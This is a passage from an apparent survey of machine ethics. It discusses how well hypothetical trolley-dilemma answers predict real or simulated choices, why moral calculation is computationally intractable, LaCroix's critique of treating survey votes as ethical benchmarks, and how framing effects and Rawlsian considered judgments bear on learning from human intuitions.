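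The participants had also answered ordinary trolley dilemmas. Their answers did not predict who would press the button, though they did predict how participants felt about the decision. The failure to predict individual choices is a bigger problem for modellers than the gap between 84% and 66%, because a modeller could correct for a uniform 18-point rise in willingness to act. But a model that had learned each person's weights from imaginary dilemmas, as Kim and colleagues' does, would apparently have predicted poorly which people would press.

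That conclusion needs some caution because each participant made only one real decision, and a single yes or no is a noisy measure of character. Since five out of six pressed the button, there was also little variation to predict. And someone who would shock one mouse to spare five might not treat people the same way.

In *What We Say and What We Do* (2012), Oriel FeldmanHall and colleagues let people keep money by allowing another person to receive painful shocks. People behaved more selfishly than answers to a hypothetical version had suggested. When the researchers made the hypothetical version more detailed, the answers came closer to people's real behaviour. The choice was a temptation rather than a moral dilemma, but the result suggests that hypothetical answers differ from behaviour partly because typical dilemmas include so little detail.

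Virtual reality gives people much more detail without harming anybody. In *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, Pucci and Gagliardi (2025) reviewed 29 papers and found a general trend towards sacrificing one person to save several. The table shows some of the studies that compared words with simulated actions.

| Study | Case | Accepted the sacrifice in words | Made the sacrifice in the simulation |
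|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues, 2014 | Switch | 76% | 95% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, first study | Footbridge | 20% | 70% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2016, second study | Footbridge | 10% | 63% |
| Francis and colleagues, 2017, first experiment | Footbridge and 14 similar cases | 33% ("acceptable"); 41% ("would do it") | 54% |

The last row shows why the wording of the question matters. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, Francis, Terbeck and colleagues (2017) divided 40 students into two groups. One group read each dilemma and answered two questions, "Is it morally acceptable?" and "Would you do it?" The other group held the handle of a robotic arm, which they pushed forward to harm the victim, against resistance that felt like a soft object, or pulled back to refuse. The students using the robotic arm chose harm more often than the others called it acceptable. But they chose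 it only 13 points more often than the others said they would, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the difference in such studies may therefore arise because judging whether an act is acceptable differs from choosing whether to do it, rather than because people act differently from how they say they would.

People who know that nobody will die may also act just to see what happens. A 2012 study of 293 people by Carlos Navarrete and colleagues counts against this explanation, at least for the switch case. In one version of their simulation, participants had to pull a lever to save the five, and 90.5% did so. In the other version, pulling it would have killed the five, and 88.5% left it alone. If participants had mainly wanted to see what happens, many more would have pulled the lever in the second version.

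The simulations also complicate the theory that emotion holds people back from sacrificing one person to save others. Navarrete and colleagues found that people who were more physically aroused were less likely to sacrifice the one, but Patil and colleagues found the opposite. In another experiment by Francis and colleagues, participants chose whether to push a lifelike sculpture of a man, and 56% did, compared with 63% in a simulation without the sculpture. Only 25 people were tested with the sculpture, so the difference means little, but the feel of a human body didn't stop most of them.

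A model fitted to questionnaires may match people's moral judgements but still be wrong about what they would do. Designers should not necessarily copy behaviour instead, because a man who pushes someone off a virtual bridge within eight seconds may later think he did wrong, and may still stand by the answer he gave earlier on paper.

### Too many options to compare

Every dilemma in these studies has two options and known outcomes. Outside the laboratory, an agent may have to find the options itself, and there can be too many to evaluate. Stenseke examines this problem in his thesis, *How to build nice robots* (2025), which includes his 2024 paper *On the computational complexity of ethics*. He finds that most of the problems he considers from consequentialism, duty-based ethics and virtue ethics become intractable. The causes include the number of combinations, uncertainty about outcomes,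 and the need to predict other agents who are also making predictions.

A problem is intractable when the time needed to solve it grows so fast with its size that no computer can solve the larger cases. Suppose a flood has stranded some people, and a rescue helicopter can make one trip with limited weight. The pilot must choose which group to take. Each person is either in the group or out of it, so *n* people form 2ⁿ possible groups. Ten people form 1,024 groups and twenty form about a million. With sixty people, a computer that checked a billion groups a second would need more than 36 years to check them all.

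If each person's rescue has a fixed value and the weights are in whole kilograms, a standard method can find the best group of sixty almost instantly, without checking every group. But the value of one rescue may depend on who else is rescued. Saving a mother might be worth more if her baby is on board, and saving a doctor might be worth more if some of the passengers are injured. With values like these, no known method can guarantee finding the best group without the time growing extremely fast in the worst cases. So if holists are right that reasons depend on context, that dependence makes morality harder to calculate as well as harder to write down.

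Reasoning from past cases can also take a lot of computation. MoralDM, the program that uses both rules and analogy, compares each new dilemma with every case it has stored. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (2015) describes this as computationally intractable for a program that stores as much knowledge as a person has, and investigates combining similar cases into generalisations instead.

Any agent will therefore need shortcuts. A rule such as "children first" takes almost no time to apply, though it may not select the best group. Human intuitions are also fast, which is one argument for copying them, since a program that tried to calculate the ideal answer instead would often never finish. But an agent's need for shortcuts doesn't mean that ours are good ones. A computer can compare far more groups than a pilot can, and might do better with shortcuts that no human could use.

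### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Designers who can't calculate the ideal answer may be tempted to treat people's answers as correct. LaCroix (2022) argues in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* that many researchers in machine ethics have done this. In machine learning, a benchmark is a dataset and a measure of performance on it. If the data are votes on the Moral Machine website and the measure is agreement with them, a high score shows that a program decides as the average visitor would. Researchers who use that score to judge how ethical the program is are treating survey data as moral facts.

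LaCroix thinks that this also misunderstands what moral dilemmas are for. Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967 to help her think about abortion, because readers were less likely to have firm opinions about trolleys. Philosophers vary such cases until people's intuitions change, then look for what caused the change. On LaCroix's account, this shows that if you have certain intuitions, then a certain principle explains them, but not that the intuitions are correct.

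He also claims that moral dilemmas have no right or wrong answer because philosophers design them to be difficult. This seems too strong, because a difficult question can have an answer. We can also use changed cases, such as the one in which the trolley's brakes work, to show that a program has made a mistake without settling what is right in the original case.

LaCroix's main argument still holds, because it depends only on the difference between what people judge to be right and what is right. LaCroix argues that researchers should say they are measuring social acceptance, even if there are no moral facts and acceptance is the closest thing to ethics a machine could achieve. Researchers often appear to think they are measuring something else. If they don't make this clear, a manufacturer could advertise a car as ethical because its decisions match the judgments of a website's visitors.

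His criticism applies better to some projects than to others. The Moral Machine's designers first presented their survey as a description of people's preferences, but several of them then helped design a system that uses the votes to decide new cases. Kim and colleagues, whom he also mentions, tested how well their model predicted individual choices, and people's answers are the right data for that purpose.

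A good score can also distract from more ordinary dangers. In 2018 a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling her bicycle across the road. According to LaCroix, the car's software kept reclassifying her and made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. The car did not face a dilemma, and agreeing with the Moral Machine's voters about whom to spare would not have saved her. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that evaluating language models mainly by how well they match human judgments may miss the moral reasoning they need in real use.

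### Correcting intuitions before copying them

Some human judgments vary with things that nobody thinks are morally relevant. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. They asked one group of participants to choose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain programme. Another group chose between the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme.

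An agent that copied both sets of answers would predict people's responses well, but it would change its policy whenever a health minister rephrased the question.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that people's judgments of trolley cases also depended on which case they read first. Professional philosophers were affected about as much as everyone else.

Researchers can reduce such effects by varying the wording and order and keeping only the judgments that stay the same. Averaging the answers is less satisfactory. A large majority of people chose the certain programme under one description of the disease, but a large majority rejected it under the other. The average, 47% in favour, suggests an even division of opinion that neither group showed. Collecting more answers of the same kind would not show which group was right. An agent might do better to report that people have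 no stable opinion about the case.

It is much harder to say where the corrections should stop. Nearly everyone agrees that the order of two questions has no moral importance, but people disagree about physical force. Joshua Greene has argued that it has no moral importance either, so our special horror at pushing the man off the footbridge is no reason to let five people die. Others think that shoving someone to his death is a worse way to treat him than redirecting a trolley. Experiments showing that force affects people's judgments can't settle this disagreement.

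### Who decides what to correct?

A designer who corrects people's moral intuitions must decide which intuitions are mistaken, and there is no agreement on who should have that authority. The philosopher Eric Dietrich proposed building machines that "implement only what is good about humanity" and would eventually replace us. White, in *A General Theory of Moral Agency Grounding Computational Implementations*, objects that this is premature because no one has yet described our best moral theories in a form a computer could use.

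The same objection applies to less ambitious projects. If a railway company programmed its switches to follow a philosopher's theory that most passengers rejected, the passengers could reasonably ask who had given the company the right to do so. If an agent learns from many people's judgments, researchers need to rely less on their own.

But it doesn't remove that need. Somebody still decides whom to ask, which cases to show them, and how to combine answers that differ between people and cultures. *Rethinking Machine Ethics* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) notes that critics have accused models trained on crowd-sourced opinions of overgeneralising from them. A majority can also be badly wrong. For example, a program that copied the shared intuitions of a slave-owning society would have helped to catch people who escaped.

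John Rawls suggested a way between copying intuitions and overruling them in his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*. He proposed starting from considered judgments, which reasonable, well-informed people make after careful thought about a case, when they have nothing to gain from the answer, and which they continue to hold. One then looks for principles that account for these judgments. In his later work, a person may revise a judgment to fit a convincing principle, or a principle to fit a judgment she can't give up. A model of considered judgments would still describe what people think, but under conditions that most of them would accept as better. Those conditions seem easier to agree on than a moral theory.

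Careful thought may not improve judgments as much as Rawls hoped. In a second study, from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions of the case, but order and wording affected their answers no less. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also influenced which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. Researchers who want considered judgments should probably show people where their answers conflict and record which ones they keep.

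People have too many moral judgments to reconcile all at once. If they may keep or give up each of forty judgments, there are about a trillion possible sets to compare. For this kind of reason, Guarini argues that we should not expect reasoners to make everything they believe fit together, but that we can ask them to treat two similar cases alike or explain the difference. A model might help by finding such pairs of cases. Guarini's network classified one abortion case as impermissible although it lay closer to the permissible cases. A designer could take a case like this back to the people who supplied the verdicts. Some would point to a difference between killing and letting die and keep both answers. Others would change their minds, and the designer would have to retrain the model.
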